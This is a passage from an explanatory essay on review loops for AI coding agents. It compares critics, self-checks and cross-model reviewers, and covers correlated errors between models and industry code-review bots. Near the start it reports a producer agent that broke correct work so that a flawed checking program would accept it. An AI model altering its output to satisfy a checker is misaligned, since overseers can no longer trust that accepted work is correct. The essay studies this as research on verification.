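Ning and colleagues then let such programs decide when a producer could deliver its work. If the program rejected a result, the harness reported only the rejection to the producer and allowed up to two more rounds. They ran each of the 44 pairings of a producer with a program twice, once from a finished attempt and once from a half-finished one. The producer delivered correct work both times in 32 of the 33 pairings where the program made no errors in tests on the new starting state, and in 1 of the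 11 where it made errors.

In one of the failures, a producer had correctly assigned issues to the current Backend team. The program rejected this, so the producer moved two of the issues to the old team, and the program accepted the faulty result. Telling producers to keep checking, with no verifier, worked better. Starting from the half-finished attempts, the two groups of producers delivered 20 and 22 correct results out of 22, compared with 17 and 16 under the programs. This isn't a fair test of a review loop, because the programs rejected work without giving a finding that the producer could check or dispute.

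## How much does a review loop improve the work, and what does it cost?

On two sets of coding and command-line tasks, a separate verifier raised the share of successful attempts by about 4 to 10 percentage points and increased the cost by at most a quarter. These figures come from a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, published in October 2026, which tested seven producer models under 17 checking arrangements. Companies that use review agents every day have reviewed far more work, but they mostly count what developers did with the findings, which measures improvement less directly.

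### Seventeen arrangements compared

Each model attempted 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts per task under each design. Without any added checking, the models succeeded on average in 55.1% of attempts on Terminal-Bench and 70.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The verifier, called a critic in the study, was always Qwen3.7-Plus. Its output costs $1.19 per million tokens (the word fragments providers charge for), compared with $5.37 for the two most expensive producers.

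The table gives average gains in percentage points. Costs are multiples of the cost of a run without added checking, and they include the critic's work and the producer's repairs.

| What the harness does | Designs | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench Verified | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the producer at the start to run its work | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
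| Reminds it during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Asks it to recheck at the end | 5 | +0.7 to +4.8 | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.13 for the best design | 1.20 for the best design |
| Tells it at the end that the task is incomplete | 3 | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Sends a separate critic | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

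The relative cost was 1.00 even with a critic included, so the producers must have spent slightly less in those runs than in the baseline runs. This saving is probably chance, because nothing in the critic designs affects the producer until it has finished its first version. The true extra cost on SWE-bench Verified is small but not zero.

The designs in the fourth row use a bluff: when the producer tries to finish, the harness sends a message that an automated check found the task incomplete, although no check was run. On Terminal-Bench, producers then typically worked for another 12 to 19 steps and changed files in 86% to 96% of runs, even though more than half of the baseline attempts were already correct. On SWE-bench Verified, the best bluff gained almost as much as the best critic. Part of the benefit of a review may therefore come from sending the producer back to work. The critic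 designs cost about a third less than the bluffs, presumably because a critic can approve good work and identify the fault when it objects.

Zhang and colleagues also built a set of 18 visual tasks, such as a playable brick-breaking game, a spreadsheet and an animated concert poster. People compared each result with a baseline result for the same task and model without knowing which was which. Each design's net preference score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. The four critic designs tested on these tasks scored between +13.2 and +23.8, while the three self-checking designs scored −3.2, −3.2 and +2.7.

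One model accounts for much of that lead. Depending on the design, adding a critic raised Qwen3.8-Max's score by 71 to 92 points and the average of the other six models by about 4 to 13. No self-checking design changed Qwen3.8-Max's score by more than 4.3 points. Since only one model jumped that much, something besides the review probably differed, such as a poor batch of baseline results. The figures for the other six models are a safer guide.

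### Why another look by the producer adds little

Coding agents already check their work without being reminded. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, examined ten agents on Terminal-Bench. They found the point where each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state and ran the official test on it. LLM judges then read the rest of the trajectory to determine what the agent had concluded from its own checks.

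The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the errors they detected. When they found nothing wrong, the solution was correct only 52% of the time.

So a producer will mostly check its work whether or not the harness tells it to. It often lacks the right test, which a separate verifier can supply. The verifier has less influence over the repair. The best of the ten agents repaired 76% of the errors it detected and the worst repaired 24%, so the same finding is probably much more useful to some producers than to others. A finding that includes a failing example may be easier to act on than an error the agent noticed by itself, but Luo and colleagues did not test that.

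The difference between self-checking and review by another agent is clearest for Kimi-K2.7-Code on SWE-bench Verified. The four critic designs raised its success rate by 13.8 to 20.7 points, while the effect of the 13 self-checking designs ranged from −6.9 to +5.7 points.

### Two repairs and a fault found too late

In the task regex-log, the producer has to write a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. The pattern should find dates in log lines that also contain an IP address, the number that identifies a computer on a network. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that found dates only when they came after the address. The model tested the pattern and declared the task done.

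The critic drew up eight checks, and one of them used this line:

```
logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1
```

The pattern found nothing. The critic told the producer that the line contained a valid date and a valid address, and that the pattern failed because the date came first. The producer's first correction still didn't find the date, and the pattern needed a lot more debugging before it passed the official test. In the baseline run, the same model's solution passed all 39 examples the model tried itself, but failed the official test.

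An agent can also find this fault without a critic. In one of the bluff runs, MiniMax-M2.5 was told that its work was incomplete, tried a line that began with the date, and fixed the pattern without help.

In the COBOL case, the critic found an accounts file one byte too long because the Python version had written a minus sign in front of the ten-digit balance. The original COBOL program stores the balance in a field of ten digits with no place for a sign. The balance became negative because the critic's shortened transaction was missing some digits of the amount, and the program read what remained as about two billion, far more than the account held.

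Qwen3.7-Max first confirmed what the COBOL program did with this transaction, then changed the Python version to drop the sign and keep ten digits, and the work passed. A customer who overspends by two billion now ends up with two billion in credit. That is absurd, but the old program did the same, and the task was to reproduce its output. In the baseline run, the same model compared both programs on a valid and an invalid transaction, found no difference, and failed the official test.

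In the third case, GLM-5.2 had to write a function that runs several jobs at once and lets them clean up after themselves if someone cancels them. Its own test showed that the cleanup didn't run, so it changed the code. The critic then found that the jobs now started their cleanup but didn't finish it. The run reached its 45-minute limit before the producer had finished another repair.

A slow producer can use up the time needed for review. In the self-checking designs, Zhang and colleagues tried interrupting producers that were still working after 80% of their time had passed. This raised one bluff's gain from 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and from 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified. None of the critic designs included an early review, but the same idea seems to apply to them.

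### What to show the critic

On the coding tasks, two of the critic designs gave the critic the task, the producer's changes and access to the workspace. The other two also gave it the producer's whole trajectory. Each range in this table covers the two designs of one kind.

| What the critic receives | Success, Terminal-Bench | Success, SWE-bench Verified | Net preference, visual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
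| Changes | 62.0–62.7% | 76.0–77.5% | +21.2 to +23.8 |
| Changes and trajectory | 63.5–64.6% | 74.9–77.0% | +13.2 to +21.6 |

Giving the critic the trajectory brought a small advantage on Terminal-Bench and none on the other two sets. The study's reported gains overstate this advantage because the researchers measured one of the changes-only designs against a baseline of 56.8% instead of 55.1%. Reading the trajectory made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive on the coding tasks.

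Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic only the task and the changes by default. That seems sensible for work like this, where the critic can look up most other things in the workspace. It would be a poor choice when the task also specifies how the producer should work, such as making a backup before deleting anything.

On the visual tasks, requiring the critic to look at the finished product raised net preference from 13.2 to 21.6 points with the trajectory, and from 21.2 to 23.8 without it.

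### More rounds or more critics

A harness can add more review by repeating it after each repair or by assigning several critics to the same version. Zhang and colleagues tried both on Terminal-Bench with one of the changes-only designs.

| Reviews | Success | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
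| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

The first review adds the most, about 6 points over this design's baseline. Three more critics or rounds add about 3 points in total.

Four critics cost less than four rounds because the producer receives all their objections together and revises once. The critics cost about 14 cents in both cases, but the producer costs 48 cents with four critics and 63 cents with four rounds. In Rajasekaran's application builder, too, the work that followed the evaluator's feedback cost several times as much as the evaluator.

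More rounds also let the critic check the repair, but a second round doesn't always improve the result. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

### How reliable the comparison is

Each model made roughly 90 attempts with each design (about 30 tasks, three attempts each), so one extra success raises a model's score by a little over a point. If the attempts were independent, chance would typically shift the difference between two designs by about 7 points for a single model and by nearly 3 points for the seven-model average. The gains from the best critic designs are well above that, but most of the differences among the four critic designs, and between two and four reviews, are not.

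The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Across 56 combinations of seven models, two benchmarks and four critic designs, the critic improved the result in 45, left it unchanged in six and made it worse in five. The average gains on SWE-bench Verified depend heavily on Kimi-K2.7-Code. Without that model, they fall from 3.9–6.6 points to 1.9–4.8 points.

The researchers chose the tasks partly by how often models had solved them, to balance easy, intermediate and hard ones. This mix makes improvements and setbacks easier to see. A team whose producer nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails can expect a smaller change from adding a critic.

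All the results also depend on one critic model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus, and most of the researchers work at Alibaba. A stronger critic might find more faults, but it would cost more, and the study doesn't show whether the extra findings would be worth the price. Qwen3.7-Plus's output already costs four times as much as that of DeepSeek V4-Flash, one of the models it reviewed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February. Engineers audited 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accept only one particular implementation, such as a function whose name isn't in the task description. Others check for features that the description doesn't mention.

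OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. The models had evidently seen these tasks in training. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

Every design faced the same tests, so these flaws alone don't explain why the critic designs beat the baseline. They could still make the measured gain too small or too large. A test that rejects correct work hides successful repairs, while a critic that has memorized the original repair may find faults it would miss in unfamiliar code.

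### Precision, recall and OpenAI's reviewer

A reviewer can fail by missing real faults or by reporting too many false ones. Recall is the share of real faults it reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are right. The self-checks that Luo and colleagues measured had 93% precision and 61% recall, so their error reports were usually right, but they missed about four in ten wrong solutions.

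Because changing a reviewer's instructions usually trades one for the other, OpenAI had to choose, and it deliberately gave up some recall for precision in the reviewer built into Codex. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of reporting a finding roughly like this:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a developer needs 10 minutes to check a finding, a real fault would have cost an hour later, and a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes. If half the findings are right, each one saves 17.5 minutes on average:

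0.5 × 60 − 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 17.5

If only one in ten is right, each finding costs the developer 8.5 minutes:

0.1 × 60 − 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −8.5

With these invented numbers, at least about 23% of the reviewer's findings must be correct for the review to be worth reading. The developer can't tell which findings are real without checking them, so below that level they have good reason to skip them all, including the correct ones. If they do, the reviewer's recall no longer matters. Comments on style may not be worth reading even when they are correct, because they save so little.

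A producer agent can handle more false alarms from a reviewer than a person can, provided it's free to reject them, because it doesn't lose patience and can often check a finding in seconds by running the probe. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar distinction for the automatic checks they use when training models to write code. Those checks are allowed to be oversensitive and are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible.

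By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, as well as all the internal ones. The team judged its success mainly by what people did with its comments. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of them. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. Over 80% of users' reactions to its comments were positive.

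These figures are only rough measures of precision. An author may make an unnecessary change because it's quicker than arguing, or may agree with a comment and leave the problem for later. Users who click a reaction may also differ from those who ignore the comment. None of the figures measures recall, because nobody knows how many faults the reviewer missed.

The team tested recall on a set of serious faults that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of these faults using a small fraction of the tokens the producer had used, although it did worse on code written by Codex than on code written by people. More computation mainly reduced false alarms. The set leaves out faults that the earlier reviewer missed, so recall on all real faults is probably lower.

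The team reports that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix. This is the most relevant result for quality, but they give no number for it. The team also built the reviewer, and OpenAI sells Codex.

### Cloudflare's specialists

In its first attempt, Cloudflare gave a model the changed lines and asked it to find bugs. The resulting false alarms included syntax errors that didn't exist and recommendations to add error handling to functions that already had it. The current system reduces false alarms in two steps. Each specialist reviewer has a list of things it should not report, such as theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions. The coordinator then drops quibbles and speculation, and checks uncertain findings against the source code.

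Cloudflare published figures for 30 days in March and April 2026. The system carried out 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests, an average of 2.7 reviews each, because it looks again when an engineer adds changes. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds. The cost depended mostly on the size and risk of the change:

| Type of change | Reviews | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial, up to 10 lines | 24,529 | $0.20 |
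| Small, up to 100 lines | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Large or security-sensitive | 78,611 | $1.68 |
| All | 131,246 | $1.19 |

At those prices, reviewing an average merge request cost a little over $3, and the month's reviews cost about $156,000. The reviewers rated about 7,400 findings as critical, so Cloudflare paid roughly $21 per critical finding. Over half of the findings were only suggestions. These costs exclude the engineers' time and the model for the lighter tasks, which Cloudflare runs on its own service and records as free.

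Cloudflare's reviews averaged 1.2 findings each, a number the company deliberately kept low. Engineers are more likely to read the comments when there are few of them, but a low number doesn't show that the comments are right. The company is proudest that engineers used the override command on only 0.6% of merge requests. This is good evidence that the system rarely gets in the way, but weaker evidence of its precision, because the system approves most changes even when it has a warning to report, and engineers can dismiss a finding by replying that they won't fix it.

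Some of Cloudflare's published figures don't quite agree. It reports 159,103 findings, but its breakdown by reviewer adds up to 145,207. It also says that the security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but in the breakdown the code quality reviewer's share is almost 9%. The costs and times may well be accurate, but the post doesn't measure how many findings were correct or how many faults the reviewers missed.

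Cloudflare says it built its internal AI systems on the products it ships, so its post also advertises those products, even though Cloudflare doesn't sell this reviewer the way OpenAI sells Codex.

### OpenHands: running the change

OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, offers a "QA agent" that checks a changed program by using it as a user would. According to *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026), the agent reads the pull request to find out which commands, pages or interfaces the change affects, then installs and builds the project. It then starts the servers, opens a browser, runs commands and sends requests. Its report includes the commands, their output and screenshots. If several quite different approaches fail, the agent reports what it couldn't verify.

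The company also provides a function that has an agent open a draft pull request, then run the available checks and fix what they find until everything passes.

The published results are for a different agent, a bot that reads code changes and comments on them. Over six months, it posted more than 1,000 reviews of over 900 pull requests in one of the company's own projects. The average time to merge a pull request fell by 58%. Wang and Smith also report that the bot's precision is approaching that of human reviewers.

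Their definitions of precision and recall are unusual. An LLM judge lists every suggestion on a pull request and checks whether the final code reflects it. Precision is the share of the bot's suggestions that made it into the code, and recall is the share of all adopted suggestions that came from the bot. If the bot makes ten suggestions and the author adopts six of them, along with four from a colleague, the bot's precision and recall are both 60%. A serious bug that both the bot and the colleague missed would not change either figure.

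This kind of recall measures the bot's share of the reviewing, so it falls when a human reviewer finds more faults, even if the bot hasn't become any worse. Counting a pull request on which the bot makes no suggestions as perfect raises the precision figure. The comparison with people is uneven because the bot usually comments first, and the author may already have fixed the obvious faults by the time human reviewers look at the code.

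The 58% reduction comes from comparing the project before and after the company introduced the bot. Wang and Smith attribute it to quick first feedback, which is plausible, since authors can fix simple problems before a person looks at the code. But the comparison can't separate the bot's effect from that of better coding models or other changes in how the team works. In the same period, the project grew from 61,000 to 148,000 lines of code. Test coverage rose by nearly 25%, and automatic analysis tools found complex code and possible security flaws to be much less common. An index of how easy the code is to maintain got worse. Wang and Smith attribute this to the project's growth, because the index counts every extra line against the code, whatever its quality. Most of the measures therefore suggest that the faster merging didn't harm quality. OpenHands sells both the bot and the QA agent,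 and it has not published comparable figures for the QA agent, even though that is the one that tests whether the program works.

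## Do the producer and the verifier miss the same errors?

The share of accepted work in a review loop that is still faulty depends on how often the producer is right and how well the verifier tells correct work from faulty work. Let a be the share of attempts that are correct, d the share of faulty attempts that the verifier rejects, and f the share of correct attempts that it rejects.

Take 100 attempts with a = 0.7, d = 0.8 and f = 0.1. The verifier misses a fifth of the 30 faulty attempts, which is 6, and accepts nine tenths of the 70 correct ones, which is 63. So 6 of the 69 accepted attempts, or 8.7%, are faulty. In general:

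share of accepted work that is faulty = (1 − a)(1 − d) / [(1 − a)(1 − d) + a(1 − f)]

Suppose the harness adds a second verifier, just as good as the first, and accepts work only if both pass it. The second verifier rejects 80% of the faulty work that the first let through if their errors are independent, and none of it if they make exactly the same errors.

| Per 100 attempts | Faulty, accepted | Correct, accepted | Share of accepted work that is faulty |
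|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| One verifier | 6 | 63 | 8.7% |
| Two verifiers, independent errors | 1.2 | 56.7 | 2.1% |
| Two verifiers, identical errors | 6 | 63 | 8.7% |
| One verifier, hard tasks (a = 0.1) | 18 | 9 | 67% |

A second verifier that makes all the same errors as the first costs as much as an independent one and adds nothing. A verifier can also share the producer's mistaken beliefs, in which case it will have a low d on that producer's work, even if it does well on other producers' work.

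The verifier in the last row is as good as the one in the second row. But it misses a fifth of faulty work, and on hard tasks so much of the work is faulty that it accepts more faulty work than correct work.

### Why fresh attempts don't lower the share

Discarding rejected work and letting the producer start again until the verifier accepts something means more tasks end with an accepted result, but it doesn't reduce the share of those results that are faulty. In the example, the verifier accepts 63 correct results and 6 faulty ones from the first 100 attempts and rejects the other 31. The 31 new attempts split in the same proportions, as does every later batch, so 8.7% of accepted results are still faulty.

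When tasks differ in difficulty, retrying raises the share of accepted results that are faulty. Suppose there are 100 tasks with a = 0.7 and 100 hard ones with a = 0.1. After one attempt at each, the verifier has accepted 96 results, and a quarter of them are faulty. If the harness keeps retrying until every task has an accepted result, about 75 of the 200 results are faulty, or 38%. The share rises because most of the extra acceptances come from the hard tasks, where most accepted results are faulty.

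*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this on short programming tasks. It used a benchmark's original, rather thin tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which solutions were correct. Among solutions that passed the thin tests, those from weaker models failed the larger set more often. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a strong model, even with unlimited attempts. With a penalty for accepting a wrong solution, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero. The models tested are old, but the same calculation applies to newer ones.

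*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to define verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the example, this is 91.3 − 70, or about 21 percentage points. On the hard tasks it is 33.3 − 10, or about 23 points, so a verifier can produce a large gain even when most of the answers it accepts are wrong. The researchers tested all 144 pairings of 12 models as solver and verifier, with up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well, and the predictions became more accurate as the number of attempts rose.

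A version repaired in a review loop is more likely to be correct than a fresh attempt, because the producer can fix the faults the verifier reports. But a fault the verifier can't detect will pass in every round.

### How similar are the mistakes of different models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

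Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often in both sets. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. The comparison with chance exaggerates the problem a little, because question writers choose wrong options that look tempting. Still, a verifier that solves the problem itself and compares answers will pass a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake as the producer.

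Kim and colleagues also used the models' answers to simulate LLM judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted the wrong answers they shared. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. A weak verifier can therefore do harm when it reviews a strong producer.

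Panickssery and colleagues (2024) reported that language models favor their own text when they act as evaluators. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether using a different model as the judge is enough to avoid this bias, with nine judges and 39 models. They measured how similar two models are by how often they give the same answers, right or wrong, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, and this agreement should not count as similarity.

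The judges then decided, without a reference answer, whether each model's free-text answers were correct. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the effect remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

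Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they paired 12 models as solvers and verifiers. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. In a comparison of 21 models, gains were largest when the verifier came from another model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Part of the reason may be that newer models already check themselves while they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models, but in only 1% to 2% of outputs from two older families.

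All of this evidence concerns answers to questions. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) offers a newer but less direct sign of shared errors in agents' work. It uses 280 chains of 20 programming requests, drawn from the histories of real projects, in which each request builds on the code left by the previous one. Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted every chain. On the first attempt, all ten failed the same 16% of the chains, and all ten completed another 16%. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one such chain would be expected.

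This shows that the same requests are hard for every model, but not that the models make the same mistake. Either way, it is a problem for review, because a requirement that ten producers overlook is probably easy for a verifier to overlook too.

### A fresh context

A verifier that starts in a new conversation is less easily influenced by the producer's account of its work. *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides from the University of Texas at Austin, recommends this arrangement.

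The measured benefit of a separate reviewer is small when both agents are the same model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and 150 errors were planted in them. The same model then reviewed the work, either in the conversation that had produced it or in a new one. Its F1 score was 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviews in the two settings also found much the same errors. Only a second review within the original conversation did significantly worse than a review in a new one, with an F1 of 21.7%.

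A new conversation didn't help much with the chains of requests either. Each request opened a new conversation, so the agent saw the existing code without any memory of writing it. But agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that had failed. They hadn't been told to look for old faults, so this wasn't a review.

A fresh context is still worth having, since it takes little to provide, but it can't remove mistakes that come from the model itself, such as a false belief about how a library behaves.

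### A different model

A producer and a verifier from different developers are less likely to share such false beliefs. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude in a new conversation found 56 of the 150 planted errors. A second such review added 8, bringing the total to 42.7%, while a review by GPT-5.4 instead added 29, bringing it to 56.7%.

The mixed pair's errors were not independent, though. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, 35 of which Claude also found. Independent reviewers would have shared about 24. The two models also missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 for independent reviewers. Suppose the second verifier in the earlier example catches 31% of the faults the first one missed, as GPT-5.4 did here. About 6.8% of the accepted work would then be faulty, much closer to the 8.7% for identical errors than to the 2.1% for independent ones.

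GPT-5.4 may also simply be the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant. A small model from another developer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Song is the only author, the paper is a preprint, and the records of the Claude reviews can't be checked against the raw output. Findings were matched to errors automatically. Most importantly, someone planted the errors, so they are not mistakes that Claude made without noticing. A test with the producer's own mistakes might show a larger advantage for a different model.

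*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested review on the producers' own mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, each wrote solutions to 116 programming puzzles, and each model then reviewed both sets. The reviewer saw the puzzle and the draft, could not run any code, and returned a final program.

| Writer | Without review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
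|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 gained 13 points from reviewing its own drafts and 18 from Claude's review, so most of the improvement did not require a different model. Claude working alone solved two more puzzles than GPT-5.5 did with Claude's review, at about half the cost. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 wrong answers and broke 13 correct ones. This fits Kim and colleagues' observation that a judge marks down correct answers to questions it would have got wrong itself.

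The damage was possible because the reviewer's version replaced the draft. If the reviewer had only reported its findings, Claude could have tested the objections and rejected the bad ones.

A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. Song classified 9.4% of the false alarms from the GPT and Gemini reviewers as caused by such gaps. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in the work did not exist. The figure is rough because the classification relied on keywords, but the problem is familiar to people who use libraries newer than a model's training data.

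A sensible rule is to choose the most capable verifier, since a weak one doesn't become useful just because a different company made it. When two candidates are about equally good, the one from a different model family than the producer is preferable.

### A prompt to find fault

Since verifiers often accept too much, many harnesses prompt them to be skeptical. Rajasekaran had to do this with his lenient evaluator. A stricter prompt usually raises d, but it tends to raise f as well, so the share of accepted work that is faulty may hardly change.

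In their review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 faulty implementations from each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. The reviewers could write and run tests, with a limit of 60 model calls per review.

Seven models, including all four Claude models, were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty work. The three OpenAI models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time. The paper also reports Youden's J, which is d − f, essentially the *VerifierBench* score scaled so that a perfect verifier scores 1 instead of 100. None of the ten models scored above 0.15, compared with 0.7 for the invented verifier from the beginning of this section.

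At that level, strictness makes little difference to the quality of accepted work. With a = 0.7, 30% of the work would be faulty without review. A lenient verifier with d = 0.2 and f = 0.05 reduces that to 27% of accepted work, and a strict one with d = 0.65 and f = 0.5 reduces it to 23%. The GPT-4.1 judge that Guo and colleagues supplied with a list of possible gaps is even stricter, with d = 0.91 and f = 0.86. It would accept only an eighth of all attempts, and 22% of those would be faulty.

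These results look much worse than the gains from critics in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. A critic can help without reliable verdicts, because an objection makes the producer look again and may contain a useful probe. In the chains, agents failed most often by breaking something the request didn't mention, which a reviewer concentrating on the request is likely to miss. Models also wrote the specifications from hidden tests, and no person has reviewed those specifications yet, so some rejected code may have been a fair reading of the text.

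False rejections do less harm in a loop than these figures suggest if the producer makes the repairs and can test its own work. In another experiment, Cuadron and Gupta told two OpenAI models at random that some of their correct work had failed. The work still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repairs. Over a chain of 20 requests, rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of reporting real failures. Prompting a verifier to find fault is therefore reasonable when it has to prove its findings, but a poor choice when its verdict is final without proof.

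### Structured disagreement

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tried to get better reviews from a single model by having two copies of it argue. All the agents in their tests were Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reviewer examines the producer's work, and a critic then examines the review. The two exchange messages for at most five rounds, during which nobody may edit the work. Once they settle on a review, the producer revises the work, and the process starts again with the new version. If they agree at once that there are no faults, the harness accepts the work.

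On 105 programming puzzles, the success rate was 77% with or without a separate reviewer running the same model, and 75% with two reviewers working independently. It rose to 82% with three reviewers and a fourth agent to combine their reports, and to 87% with the reviewer and the critic.

The same method was at first the worst of those tested on another benchmark, with an F1 of 0.457 compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer. The task was to write review comments on 100 real code changes, which an LLM judge compared with human reviewers' comments. Qiu and Gill traced the low score partly to what they call false consensus. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently but cited no code, the critic gave in, and the final review omitted the bug. In another case, the critic confirmed the reviewer's vague suspicions and added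 one of its own.

They then changed the critic's instructions so that it has to choose one of three responses:

- **Agreement:** the reviewer keeps all its findings.
- **Disagreement with evidence:** the critic cites code that contradicts a finding, and the reviewer revises the finding.
- **Disagreement without evidence:** the critic explains its concern, and the reviewer must find code that confirms the bug or drop the finding.

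F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the five methods. The improvement may be smaller on other code, because the researchers derived the new instructions from cases in this benchmark and then tested them on the same benchmark.

The method solved 75.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.6% for the same agent without review. It solved 18 more tasks and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. In one of those tasks, the agent working alone had treated a symptom in the plotting library matplotlib. The reviewer made the same mistake, but the critic noticed it and led the producer to the function that was causing the problem. But in a task from the astronomy library astropy, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. The critic did not challenge the question, and the producer added code for that case, which broke a correct solution.

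Structured disagreement therefore seems to catch some errors that a single review by the same model misses. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation, since the comparison doesn't control for the number of tokens. Arguing also doesn't give either copy information that the model lacks. If both copies have learned the same false claim about a library, the critic has no basis for objecting.

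### Probes that don't depend on either model's opinion

Suppose the shop asks for invoice totals rounded to whole dollars. The producer uses Python's `round()` and believes it always rounds halves up. A verifier with the same belief reads the code and finds nothing wrong. But if it runs the code on a total of $2.50, it gets 2, because Python rounds halves to the nearest even number. The probe exposes the error both models made because its result doesn't depend on what they believe.

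Running code corrects the verifier's errors about what the code does, but it doesn't change the verifier's ideas about what is worth testing. If the verifier tried $3.50, the result would be 4, as both agents expect, and the error would go unnoticed. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers could also run tests, but their tests distinguished the faulty implementation from the correct one in only 4% to 19% of the pairs.

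It also can't correct a shared misreading of the task. For example, the shop may have wanted each line of the invoice rounded before they were added up, while both agents thought it wanted only the total rounded. The verifier will calculate its expected results from the same misreading, the program's output will match them, and each additional probe will make the work look more certain. Using a different model may help if it reads the request differently. Otherwise, the correct expectation has to come from someone who knows what the shop wants.

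Some tasks come with rules that anyone can use to check an answer, as Sudoku does. Lu and colleagues found that verification brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions of fact. To check a historical date, a model needs the same knowledge it would need to answer the question, so it is likely to repeat the mistake unless it can look the date up.

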